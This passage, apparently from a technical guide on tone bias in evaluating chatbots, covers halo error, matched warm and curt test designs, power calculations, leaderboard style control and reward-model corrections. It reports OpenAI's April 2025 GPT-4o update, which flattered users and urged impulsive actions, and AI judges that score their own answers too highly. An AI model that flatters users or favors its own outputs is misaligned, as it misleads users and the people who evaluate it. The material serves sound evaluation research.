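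Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993), in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, reviewed the research behind the traditional view that halo error is common and harmful, and that it inflates correlations because a general impression influences specific ratings. They concluded that every major part of this view was wrong or problematic. They also urged a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research. A halo index is a statistic meant to show how much halo a set of ratings contains, such as the average correlation between criteria. Under the moratorium, a designer couldn't call a new rating form better just because it lowered that correlation.

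Researchers have disagreed about what "halo" means and how to measure it. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) complained that studies used the word for different statistics, and Balzer and Sulsky (1992), in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, found no agreed definition. *Beyond reliability*, a 2024 study of people who score performances in simulation exercises, noted that there was still no standard way to calculate halo and used the spread of each rater's scores.

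An index can also miss halo. Some studies found "negative halo", meaning that ratings correlated less than the traits did. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* argues that this can happen when raters show ordinary halo but also judge each trait imperfectly. Suppose two traits really correlate at 0.60, and random error makes up half the variation in each set of ratings. The error alone would reduce the correlation to 0.30. If halo then raises it to 0.45, a researcher who compares 0.45 with 0.60 will see no halo, although halo has raised the correlation by half. And if every answer is equally warm and warmth adds a point to every accuracy score, the correlation doesn't change.

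More elaborate indices have similar problems. Sunkavalli's measure of halo for human raters ranged from .00 to .26 when the analysis included only people and from .36 to .59 when it also included AI models, even though the human raters and their scores were the same in both analyses.

### Building matched responses

A crossed design removes the real correlation between warmth and accuracy by making half of the warm responses and half of the curt responses correct. If the warm and curt versions differ only in tone and raters still score the warm ones as more accurate, the difference comes from the raters.

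The designer starts with prompts that have checkable answers, gets one correct and one incorrect answer to each, and produces both in two tones. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, used this method with trivia questions. They collected correct and incorrect answers in a neutral tone from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, then had a warm version of the chatbot rewrite them. This kept the facts in the two versions closer than asking for new warm answers would have. Each warm answer opened with "Amazing question!" and ended with a cheerful offer to explore the topic further.

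Next, the designer checks that the tone changed. Yazan and colleagues' participants rated the warm chatbot's warmth at 5.66 out of 7 and the neutral one's at 4.78. The difference was statistically significant but less than a point, because people found the neutral chatbot fairly warm too. A test with such a small contrast could miss spillover that would appear with a brusque version. It is best to have a separate group rate the tone beforehand, so the main raters don't start thinking about it.

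The warm and curt versions also need a check that their content matches. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how AI models report statistical results, uses an AI judge to compare each response with the correct interpretation of the data. The judge sets one flag if the substantive conclusion has changed and another if only the tone has. For a crossed design, the judge should instead compare the two versions with each other, and the designer should keep the pairs that get the tone flag but not the content flag.

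Even the coffee-cart responses would fail a strict check. The warm miss has a suggestion that the owner "might add a line on winter sales", while the curt miss gives this as an instruction. The warm catch is also more than twice as long as the curt catch, and raters tend to prefer longer responses. The designer should give both misses the same advice before running the test. Adding a flat sentence to the curt versions, such as "This reply covers the plan's monthly revenue, costs and profit", would make them longer without making them warmer.

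### Assigning the raters

Each rater should see one version of each prompt, chosen at random. For example, a rater might see a warm response that catches the problem for the coffee cart, a curt one that misses it for a bakery, and a warm one that misses it for a bicycle shop. The instructions, pay and time limits should match those of the real project, since results from unusually careful raters reveal little about hurried ones.

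Raters should score accuracy before they learn the right answer, unless the real rating form supplies it. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), each participant judged one conversation in which a chatbot answered a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine, correctly or incorrectly. Participants rated how accurate the answer seemed before learning whether it was right. A designer could also give a random half of the raters the correct answer at the start. If tone affects only the uninformed half's ratings, raters were using it to fill a gap in their knowledge, and supplying the answer solves the problem. If tone affects both halves equally, the form needs a different fix.

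### Estimating the effects

The following numbers are invented. They are average ratings out of 7 for how accurate each response is about the plan's finances.

| | Warm | Curt | Effect of tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (catches the error) | 6.0 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| Wrong (misses the error) | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |

The effect of content is the average for the correct responses minus the average for the wrong ones:

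content effect = (6.0 + 5.2) / 2 − (4.1 + 2.9) / 2 = 5.6 − 3.5 = 2.1

Spillover is the average for the warm responses minus the average for the curt ones:

spillover = (6.0 + 4.1) / 2 − (5.2 + 2.9) / 2 = 5.05 − 4.05 = 1.0

These raters do respond to the error, but a friendly tone makes up for nearly half of the lost points. They still rated the curt response that caught the problem (5.2) above the warm one that missed it (4.1). If the error had been minor and lowered the rating by only 0.5 points, the warm, wrong response would probably have scored higher.

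Warmth also raises ratings more when the answer is wrong, by 1.2 points compared with 0.8 for a correct answer. Landy and Sigall found a similar pattern in essay grading, where the writer's photograph affected ratings of bad essays more. However, a correct response that already scores 5.2 has less room to rise on a 7-point scale. This could explain the difference even if raters gave warmth the same weight in both cases.

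With many prompts and raters, a regression gives the same estimates and adjusts for differences in rater strictness and prompt difficulty. The meaning of the coefficient for "warm" depends on how the variables are coded. If "warm" and "correct" are each 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the regression includes their interaction, the coefficient is the effect of warmth on the ratings of wrong answers only, which is 1.2 here. If both are coded +½ for yes and −½ for no, it is the average spillover across right and wrong answers, which is 1.0.

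For preference comparisons, it is better to pair a catch with a miss and vary which one is warm. Asking raters whether the warm miss or the curt miss is more accurate would exaggerate the problem, since the two are equally accurate and tone may be the only basis for choosing. Suppose raters shown a catch and a miss pick the catch 90% of the time when it is the warm one and 75% of the time when it is the curt one. By the reward formula given earlier, catching the error is worth about 1.65 and warmth about 0.55, a third as much.

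### Why accuracy makes the cleaner test

If the numbers in the table were ratings of overall quality, they wouldn't be evidence of spillover, because the warm catch may be more useful to some owners. We would have to decide how much friendliness is worth before we could tell how much of its extra 0.8 points was deserved.

Raters asked only about the plan's finances have no good reason to score the two catches differently, so the whole difference in scores counts as error. The question has to be that narrow because a rater asked about accuracy in general could fairly mark down the opening compliment, and that deduction would hide some of the spillover.

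An accuracy test doesn't measure how much tone distorts ratings of clarity or usefulness, where raters have more room for interpretation. A designer who finds spillover even in ratings of arithmetic should expect it in those ratings too, but finding none in arithmetic is weaker evidence about them.

### How many ratings the test needs

A small test can easily miss spillover. The usual formula for comparing two averages is:

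ratings per tone = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference, known as 80% power. Suppose ratings of the same response have a standard deviation of 1.5, and the designer wants to detect a spillover of 0.3:

2 × 7.84 × (1.5 / 0.3)² = 392

The test therefore needs about 392 independent ratings per tone, or 196 for each of the four kinds of response. Detecting half the difference would take four times as many. The invented spillover of 1.0 is large enough to detect with 36 ratings per tone.

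Differences between effects are harder to detect than the effects themselves. With 196 ratings of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for a spillover of 1.0 would run from about 0.8 to 1.2. The interval for the 0.4-point difference in spillover between wrong and correct answers would run from just below 0 to about 0.8, so the designer couldn't be confident that tone matters more for wrong answers. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 441 ratings of each kind, or 1,764 in all.

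The formula applies to independent ratings, and ten ratings from one person aren't independent. If each rater scores ten responses in a single tone, and ratings by the same person correlate at 0.1, the test needs 1.9 times as many ratings, or about 745 per tone. Having each rater score both tones, on different prompts, reduces this problem because a strict rater then lowers both averages.

Before starting, the designer should decide how much spillover the project can tolerate. With 392 ratings per tone, an estimate of zero would still be compatible with a true effect of up to about 0.2 points. Spillover of that size may be acceptable if the chatbots being compared differ by a whole point, but not if they differ by 0.2.

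### How a crossed test can mislead

Unmatched content can produce false signs of spillover or hide real spillover. If the warm version also explains the multiplication more clearly, raters may find the result easier to confirm, and the version's higher score will look like a reward for warmth. If it adds "you're nearly ready for the bank", raters may rightly mark it down, and the deduction will offset some of the points it gained from undeserved trust.

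Raters who see both the warm miss and the curt miss will probably notice the identical figures and score them alike to be consistent. The test would then find no spillover, even in raters who would show plenty of it in ordinary work. Others may guess the purpose and give the answers they think the designer wants. Mixing in unrelated responses makes the pattern harder to spot, and asking raters at the end what the study was testing shows how many guessed.

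Adding more raters can't make up for using too few prompts. Suppose the true spillover averages 0.3 points but varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5. A test on the coffee-cart plan alone might measure 0.8 or −0.2 very precisely, but neither figure would reliably predict the spillover for another business plan. If the designer spreads the 392 ratings per tone over six prompts, the chance of detecting the average effect is about 25%, not 80%. It rises to just over 60% with 40 prompts and about 76% with 200.

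Essay research has often had this weakness. *Pursuing fair writing assessment* (Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Rezaei and Lovorn with just two altered texts. Raters gave good marks for content to a text that had good grammar and spelling but didn't address the topic, and poor marks to one that addressed the topic with bad grammar and spelling. This result may depend on those two texts. Trüb and colleagues instead had 200 trainee teachers each rate four of 35 unaltered stories by sixth-graders, and compared their scores with those of trained experts. Spelling and vocabulary influenced the trainees' other scores the most. Real stories make the result more representative, but features of real writing tend to occur together, so it's harder to tell which one caused the bias.

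The experiment by Yazan and colleagues shows several of these difficulties. Its 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a warm or neutral chatbot, and could also search the web. The chatbot was wrong half the time. The researchers measured whether people chose the chatbot's answer, which is a reasonable sign of whether they thought it was accurate. They reported that warmth increased agreement with wrong answers (p = .030). The effect on correct answers wasn't statistically significant (p = .057), but it was almost the same size, with warmth roughly doubling the odds of agreement in both cases. The experiment therefore gives no real evidence that warmth matters more when the chatbot is wrong. That claim would require a direct test of the difference between the two effects.

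Their analysis allowed some questions to draw more agreement than others, but it assumed that warmth had the same effect on all six. They also excluded people who had agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes. Those people may not have been trying, but if a warm tone leads some users to accept everything quickly, the rule removes the people the tone affected most. Excluding raters for failing questions unrelated to the result is safer. The correct answers can also change. After the experiment ended, updated figures showed that Guyana, rather than Suriname, had the most forest per person.

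### Looking for halo in old ratings

A developer may have thousands of old ratings and no budget for an experiment. The developer could compare them with expert scores, as Trüb and colleagues did, but experts cost money and may show halo effects too. Murphy and colleagues were pessimistic about the other options, writing that "it is impossible to separate true from illusory halo in most field settings." Eckes and Jin argue that this is no longer true in general, because of a statistical model that Jin and Chiu (2022) introduced in *A mixture Rasch facets model for rater's illusory halo effects*.

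Their model extends the Rasch facets model, which explains each score by the quality of the work, the difficulty of the criterion and the severity of the rater. Sachdeva (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used facets models to compare nine AI models with human raters of hate speech, and found differences in severity and in how they used the rating scale. For a scale with several points, the basic equation is:

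ln(P(score *k*) / P(score *k* − 1)) = quality − difficulty − step − severity

The left side is the log-odds of getting a score of *k* rather than the score just below it. The step is the extra difficulty of reaching *k* on that criterion.

The mixture model assumes two kinds of rater. Normal raters follow the equation above. Halo raters don't distinguish between criteria, so for them the model replaces the separate difficulties and steps with a single set that applies to every criterion. The model also estimates the probability that each rater is a halo rater.

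Suppose accuracy is a hard criterion (difficulty 1), clarity is an easy one (−1), and a response has a quality of 0.5. With steps and severity set to zero, a normal rater choosing between two neighboring scores gives the higher one 38% of the time for accuracy and 82% for clarity. A halo rater gives it 62% of the time for both. Over many responses, the model can detect a halo rater because they score accuracy as high as clarity, while other raters score accuracy much lower.

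This works only if the criteria differ in difficulty. Otherwise both kinds of rater should behave alike, and the model can't separate them. The model also assumes that each rater has halo throughout or not at all, and that one number can describe the quality of a response. The second assumption fits the curt catch badly if raters find it excellent on accuracy and poor on usefulness. Raters also need enough responses in common, directly or through other raters, for the model to compare their severity.

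The model classified more than 99% of raters correctly when Jin and Chiu simulated ratings that fitted it. Eckes and Jin got less decisive results when they applied it to real ratings from the writing section of a German exam for international university applicants. Trained specialists had scored the essays on a four-point scale.

| | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 18 | 12 |
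| Examinees | 307 | 206 |
| Criteria | 3 | 9 |
| Essays per rater | 19 to 68 | 29 or 30 |
| Raters with a halo probability of at least 95% | 0 | 3 |
| Average change in an examinee's rank after allowing for halo | 1.3 places | 0.8 places |

In the first dataset, the highest halo probability for any rater was 74%, which Eckes and Jin considered too uncertain to act on. The mixture model did not fit the scores better than the basic one in either dataset. These raters may have had little illusory halo, or the model may have lacked the data to find it, because each rater had scored few essays and several criteria were about equally difficult. Eckes and Jin suggest looking closely at the three flagged raters' scores and using the findings in rater training. *Does Rating Time Predict Illusory Halo?* (2026) extends the approach by adding rating time, which could help show whether flagged raters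 are rushing.

For AI ratings, the model has a more basic limitation, because it detects raters who don't distinguish between the criteria, not raters who are influenced by a friendly tone. Someone who adds a point to every score of every warm response, but still treats accuracy as harder to score well on than clarity, would look normal. If all the raters do this, the model will count the extra points as part of the warm responses' quality. The model can therefore help a developer choose which raters to check or retrain, but the developer still needs a crossed test even if the model flags no one.

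## Correcting scores after they are collected

A developer who knows roughly how much a friendly tone affects ratings can subtract that effect from scores it has already collected. This costs much less than rewriting every response or hiring new raters, and anyone who doubts the correction can undo it because the original ratings are still there. But the subtraction can also remove part of the score that reflects real quality.

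### Adding a cue to the comparison formula

The formula given earlier for preference comparisons is called the Bradley-Terry model. Corrections are easiest to see when it is written in log-odds, the natural logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by B's:

ln(P(A wins) / P(B wins)) = quality of A − quality of B

Log-odds of 0 mean an even contest. To allow for a character cue such as warmth, the developer adds a term:

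ln(P(A wins) / P(B wins)) = (quality of A − quality of B) + coefficient × (cue in A − cue in B)

The coefficient is the amount by which a one-point difference in the cue shifts the log-odds when quality is equal.

Suppose two chatbots review business plans, and a separate group of people scores each reply for warmth. When chatbot A's reply is one point warmer than chatbot B's, raters choose A 64% of the time, which is log-odds of 0.575. If the coefficient for warmth is 0.4, the remaining quality difference is:

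0.575 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.175

That converts back to a win rate of about 54%. A would still win if both chatbots were equally warm, but warmth accounts for about 70% of its lead.

The corrected figure is also less certain than the original. If the 64% comes from 1,000 independent comparisons, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 67%. If the coefficient comes from a separate experiment and has a standard error of 0.1, the interval for the corrected win rate runs from about 49% to 60%, so the developer can no longer be confident that A is better.

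### Where the coefficient comes from

Developers usually use logistic regression to find the quality score for each chatbot and the coefficient for each cue that together best fit all the recorded choices.

A regression can separate quality from a cue such as warmth only if the difference in that cue varies across comparisons. Suppose raters choose A 64% of the time when A's reply is a point warmer, 54% when the two are equally warm and 44% when B's is a point warmer. Each one-point step changes the log-odds by about 0.4, so that is the coefficient for warmth. But if A were a point warmer in every comparison, only the 64% figure would be available. A quality lead of 0.575 in log-odds with no effect of warmth would fit that figure as well as a quality lead of 0.175 with a warmth coefficient of 0.4.

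Estimating the warmth coefficient from existing ratings requires chatbots that are warmer in some replies than in others. If a chatbot's warmth is fixed, its quality score can absorb the effect of warmth on its ratings, so adding more chatbots like it doesn't help. A developer whose chatbots never vary in warmth has to get the coefficient from an experiment with matched responses.

### Style control on public leaderboards

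The best-known use of this method is on Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a website started by the research group LMSYS. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, August 2024) introduced the site's "style control", which added four features to the Bradley-Terry regression: the answer's length and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages.

LMSYS measured each feature as a proportional difference. For length, this is:

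(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

A 20-token difference therefore has a value of 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS then normalized the features to make their coefficients comparable. Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249. If two models were otherwise equal, an answer one unit longer on the normalized scale would win about 56% of the time.

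Some models' ranks changed a great deal, and the changes depended on which features the regression included.

| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok 2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

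Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2 mini were tied for sixth place before the full correction and were 14 places apart after it. Claude 3 Opus ranked 14th, 8th or 10th, depending on what was counted as style.

The coefficients also depend on which other features are in the regression. When LMSYS left out length, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer and the effect of length was attributed to the lists. Likewise, if friendly replies are longer, a regression that includes warmth but not length will attribute the effect of length on votes to warmth.

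### Adjusting for cheerfulness

Tone suggests much more about an author's character than length or formatting does. Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to tone and emoji in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025). They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash classify the chatbot's tone in each conversation on a five-step scale from very negative ("strongly dismissive," angry or sarcastic) to very positive (extremely enthusiastic or cheerful). They told it to ignore the user's messages and how pleasant the subject was.

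| Feature | Coefficient with all features included | Coefficient with only tone and emoji included |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | – |
| Headers | 0.029 | – |
| Lists | 0.020 | – |
| Bold text | 0.014 | – |
| Number of emoji | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |

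Cheerful replies did better than neutral ones, but the coefficient for length was about eight times that for a very positive tone. About a third of the apparent benefit of a very positive tone disappeared when the regression also included length and formatting. Emoji made almost no difference. After the full correction, which covered length and formatting as well as tone, Grok 3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. These changes therefore can't all be attributed to tone.

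Chen and colleagues also counted wins by tone without correcting for anything else. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But very negative replies also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. The researchers think this reflects requests such as "Roast me," where the user wants an insult. In such cases, correcting with a single coefficient for warmth would wrongly raise the insulting reply's score to make up for a lack of warmth that had helped it win.

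In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, a preliminary analysis of votes from the same website, Caoui (2025) found that users' tastes also differ, mainly over features such as tone, verbosity and formatting. Suppose half the raters of the business-plan reviews have a warmth coefficient of 0.8 and the rest don't care about warmth. With the same quality difference of 0.175, the first half would choose A about 73% of the time and the second half about 54%. Together they would choose it about 63% of the time, nearly the same as if everyone had a coefficient of 0.4. Correcting with 0.4 would adjust too little for the first half and too much for the second.

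### Leaderboard corrections in 2026

Arena still uses style control, and its *FAQ* gives this as one reason for choosing the Bradley-Terry model, which easily accommodates extra features. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control, so readers can see how much the correction matters. Other leaderboards make similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that controls for length, formatting and loading time. Slow loading can annoy users even though it doesn't appear in the text.

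A correction that works for one kind of task may not suit another. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena put its search leaderboard back on the ordinary model in August 2025 because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. The changelog runs from July 2025 to October 2026 and has no entry on tone or sentiment.

Arena made two other corrections in May 2026. It had begun taking a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats and turning them, partway through, into contests between two random models. Voters in these contests favored the reply on the left, and they favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a feature for each bias to the regression. The second bias resembles spillover, since users may trust a familiar style, but a reply from the same company's model may also fit the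 conversation better.

Small corrections matter most when the leading models are close. On November 22, 2026, the top two models on the text leaderboard were 7 points apart, according to Arena (2026). With that gap, the leader would win at most about 51% of comparisons. Using the 2025 coefficient, a model one unit higher on the scale for very positive tone would win 50.7% of comparisons against an otherwise equal model, which is a similar advantage.

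A developer can run the same analysis on its own votes with LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the free software behind the leaderboard. It handles extra features and calculates confidence intervals, but someone still has to measure the warmth of each reply.

### Separating impressions from ratings on several criteria

When raters score a response on several criteria, the similarity of each rater's scores gives some information about halo. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, used this similarity to correct ratings from Japanese crowdworkers, who rated 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles from 1 to 5 on coherence, organization, writing style, readability and overall quality.

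In one version of the task, workers rated a text on a single criterion, and the researchers published the task for each criterion on a different day. In the other, workers rated all five criteria at once, which cost 5 cents for the five ratings instead of 10. Workers who rated everything at once gave more uniform scores. The average variance among one worker's scores for the same text was 0.338 instead of 0.538 for reviews, and 0.404 instead of 0.558 for profiles. Average scores barely changed. The researchers attribute the uniformity to halo, though some of the extra variance in the separate ratings may have come from changes in workers' moods between days.

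Their basic statistical model explains each rating by the quality of the text, the leniency of the worker and the criterion. It treats five high scores from one worker as five separate pieces of evidence that the text is good. The improved model adds an impression, which one worker forms of one text and which affects all five scores:

impression = overall quality of the text + leniency of the worker + random variation

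rating = impression + strength or weakness on this criterion + usual level for this criterion + random error

Under this model, five high scores from one worker may mean only that the worker happened to like the text. The model is Bayesian, so it starts with a rough estimate of every unknown, such as that a text's quality is near the middle of the scale, and revises it to fit the ratings. Ito and Kashima also tried assuming that a worker's scores for a text are equally noisy on every criterion.

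To test the models, they treated the average of 100 separate ratings as the truth and tried to recover it from the ratings of five to ten workers who had rated everything at once. The table gives the average rank correlation between the models' estimates and that truth for overall quality, using ten workers.

| Model | Reviews | Profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.314 | 0.736 |
| With impressions | 0.537 | 0.716 |
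| With equal noise | 0.037 | 0.816 |
| With both | 0.602 | 0.822 |

The combined model did best on both kinds of text, but the results were unstable. With six workers rating profiles, it did worse than the basic model (0.672 against 0.734). For the "overall" criterion on profiles, with ten workers, it scored 0.382 against the basic model's 0.582. The basic model did twice as well on reviews with seven workers (0.641) as with ten, although more data ought to help. Part of the combined model's advantage may therefore come from the basic model being badly fitted. The comparison included only these models, so a designer should also check whether a plain average does as well.

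Like Jin and Chiu's model of halo raters, this one can't detect the effect of a friendly tone that raises every worker's ratings equally, so it counts the extra points as quality. Adding a term for warmth wouldn't fix this by itself, because each text has its own quality score, which can include the effect of its warmth. The designer would also need warm and curt versions of the same content that share a quality score.

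### Correcting AI judges and reward models

An independent measure of quality makes it much easier to tell favoritism from a fair judgment. An AI judge that gives its own answers high marks may be biased, or its answers may be better. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used such a measure to test whether AI judges favor their own answers. Nine language models each answered 596 prompts and then judged the resulting 5,364 answers. Three trained people also scored every answer on six criteria, such as completeness and factual correctness.

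Leaving out the terms for individual criteria and for models from the same company, their regression is:

judge's score = strictness of the judge + *b* × human score + bias × (1 if the judge wrote the answer, 0 if not)

In the researchers' example, *b* is 0.8 and the bias is 0.25. If people give two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.4 to the other model's answer and 0.65 to its own. In the real data, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human scores justified, and also tended to favor models from the same family. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low.

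To measure the effect of warmth instead, a developer can replace the last term with a warmth score, then subtract the estimated effect from the judge's scores. But if people also score friendly answers too highly, comparing the judge with people won't reveal the bias they share. For the business plans, a record of whether each reply caught the error is a safer comparison.

The human scores need to be precise as well as unbiased. If they are noisy, the regression will only partly adjust for real differences in quality, so if the warm answers really are better, some of their advantage will look like bias. In Spiliopoulou and colleagues' data, agreement between the three raters averaged only 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although all three gave the same score 81% of the time. The first measure can be low when most answers get similar scores.

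Correcting a reward model is harder than correcting a leaderboard, because a reward model scores each reply from its text, so the score can depend on that reply's warmth. A leaderboard's single quality score for each chatbot can't represent the warmth of a particular reply. A developer can add a separate warmth term when training a reward model and remove it afterwards, but the rest of the model may have learned to reward warmth too.

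The training examples can discourage this. The developer writes the same answer in a warm and a curt version and trains the reward model to treat the pair as a tie. If *P* is the model's predicted chance that the warm version wins, the penalty for each pair is:

penalty = −½ ln *P* − ½ ln(1 − *P*)

This is smallest when both versions have the same reward (*P* = 0.5). The developer should add pairs in which a curt, correct answer beats a warm, wrong one, and an equal number in which a warm, correct answer beats a curt, wrong one, so that the model has to detect the error instead of relying on tone.

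The reward model might learn to ignore only the compliments it saw in training, so the developer should test it on warm replies from a different writer. Reber and colleagues' double-rewriting method for reward models would show how much warmth still affects its scores. Ties also teach the model that warmth has no value, which is wrong for an apology, so it makes sense to use them only for requests such as checking a plan's arithmetic.

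Correcting for tone cannot give a reply credit for something raters never noticed. In the first coffee-cart example, 60% of raters preferred the warm reply that missed a $9,000 error to the curt reply that caught it (log-odds of 0.405). If the warm reply is one point warmer and the coefficient on warmth is 0.4, the corrected difference is almost zero, so the two replies look equally good. Raters who had done the multiplication would have strongly preferred the curt reply, but measuring that preference requires new ratings.

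### Removing too much or too little

Correcting scores for warmth removes real differences in quality when warmth and quality are correlated. Suppose raters don't care about warmth, but the better of two chatbots is also one point warmer and scores 0.4 higher because of its quality. A regression with warmth as its only feature will estimate a coefficient of 0.4, and subtracting the estimated effect of warmth will erase the better chatbot's lead.

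Giving each chatbot its own quality score, as leaderboards do, prevents that mistake, but it doesn't help if a chatbot's warmer replies are also its better ones. LMSYS acknowledged this problem for length, because an answer that explains its reasoning step by step may be both longer and more likely to be right. Chen and colleagues gave the same warning about positive tone.

Warmth can also be part of the quality, as when a nervous owner keeps reading a friendly reply and fixes the plan. Subtracting its whole effect then penalizes the chatbot for being useful. If half the effect is legitimate, the developer should subtract only 0.2:

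0.575 − 0.2 = 0.375

This is a win rate of about 59%, compared with 54% after the full correction.

Measuring warmth badly causes the opposite error. If about half the variation in warmth scores within each chatbot's replies is labeling error, the regression will estimate a coefficient of roughly 0.2 when the true one is 0.4. The errors largely cancel when the developer averages over many replies, so A will still look about one point warmer, and the correction will again give 0.375. This time the 59% is too high, because half the spillover remains. A sound decision to keep half the effect would give the same figure, so the developer couldn't tell from the corrected result which had happened.

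Labeling errors on this scale are plausible, since *Feedback Forensics* reports that even its own researchers often disagreed about which of two responses was more confident. Averaging several people's warmth scores reduces the error, but it doesn't help with cues that nobody measured, such as sounding honest without being friendly.

### What an experiment can settle

A crossed design can show how much of the coefficient comes from tone. Suppose ordinary votes give a coefficient of 0.4 per point of warmth, but votes between matched replies with the same content give only 0.2. If the prompts and raters were similar, the other 0.2 probably came from better content in the warmer replies, and the developer shouldn't subtract it.

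The remaining 0.2 is an effect of tone on preference, but it isn't necessarily all error. Asking raters only about accuracy would show whether tone also distorts their judgments of fact. But the developer couldn't subtract the accuracy effect from 0.2, because a given change in log-odds means something different for each question. To find out whether warmth helps, the developer could randomly send owners either a warm or a curt reply and count how many in each group correct their plans before meeting the bank.

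Even then, some owners might enjoy the warm reply more without doing anything differently. Whether to count that enjoyment as quality depends on what the developer wants the chatbot to be good at, and experiments can't settle that question. But the developer can check whether counting it would change the result.

| Share of the warmth effect counted as quality | Corrected win rate if A won 64% of the votes | Corrected win rate if A won 57% of the votes |
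|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 47% |
| Half | 59% | 52% |
| All | 64% | 57% |

These figures use the original coefficient of 0.4. With 64% of the votes, A wins no matter how much of warmth's effect is legitimate, so people who disagree about the value of warmth can still agree on the better chatbot. With 57%, A loses if none of the effect is legitimate and wins if half of it is. The developer should decide how much of the effect to count as legitimate before seeing which chatbot that decision favors.

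## Using the two scores in training and release decisions

A developer with a quality score and a character score for every response still has to choose what to train on and which version to release. The choice is easy if one candidate scores higher on both. If the scores disagree, the developer has to decide how much quality can make up for bad character. OpenAI faced this problem in April 2025, when its formal tests favored a new version of ChatGPT but some of its testers had doubts that weren't recorded in any score.

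### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

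For example, suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 points below a candid one on the original signals, and each of two new signals favors the flattering answer by 0.3 points. The candid answer still scores 0.2 points higher if either new signal is added alone, but the flattering answer scores 0.1 points higher if both are added.

Before the launch, the update did well in offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of prompts, and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried it. OpenAI also had experts chat with the model, in what it informally calls "vibe checks," and some of them said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some experts were more concerned about a change in tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

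OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and a few people's subjective doubts. It launched the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, and later said this was "the wrong call." By Sunday the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback.

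The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and consider letting volunteers try some updates early. It also said it would treat problems with personality, deception, reliability and hallucination (making things up) as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.

### What one tester's doubt is worth

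The case shows that people can notice a problem with a model's character before anyone has a measure for it. But the testers' doubts were hard to act on, because nobody could tell from "slightly off" what was wrong, how often it happened or whether it mattered more than a better score in mathematics.

One case can't show how reliable such doubts are. OpenAI described them after it knew how the launch had turned out, and it didn't say how often testers had felt the same about updates that caused no trouble. Suppose one update in ten has a serious character problem, and testers feel uneasy about 90% of the bad updates and 30% of the good ones. Then only a quarter of the updates that make them uneasy are bad:

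0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25

When testers are uneasy about an update, the chance of a serious problem rises from 10% to 25%. That easily justifies a few days of further testing, but giving testers a veto would block three good updates for every bad one. To find out the real figures, a developer should have testers write down their impressions of every update, with an example of what bothered them, before they see any test results, and then compare these notes with what happens after launch.

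The case also does not show that user feedback always teaches flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human preference comparisons. In two of them, people chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 and 8.6 percentage points. In the third, the gap was only 1.5 points. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a fact correctly. These were comparisons rather than thumbs ratings, but they suggest that a developer should check its own feedback before discarding it.

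### Blocking a release in 2026

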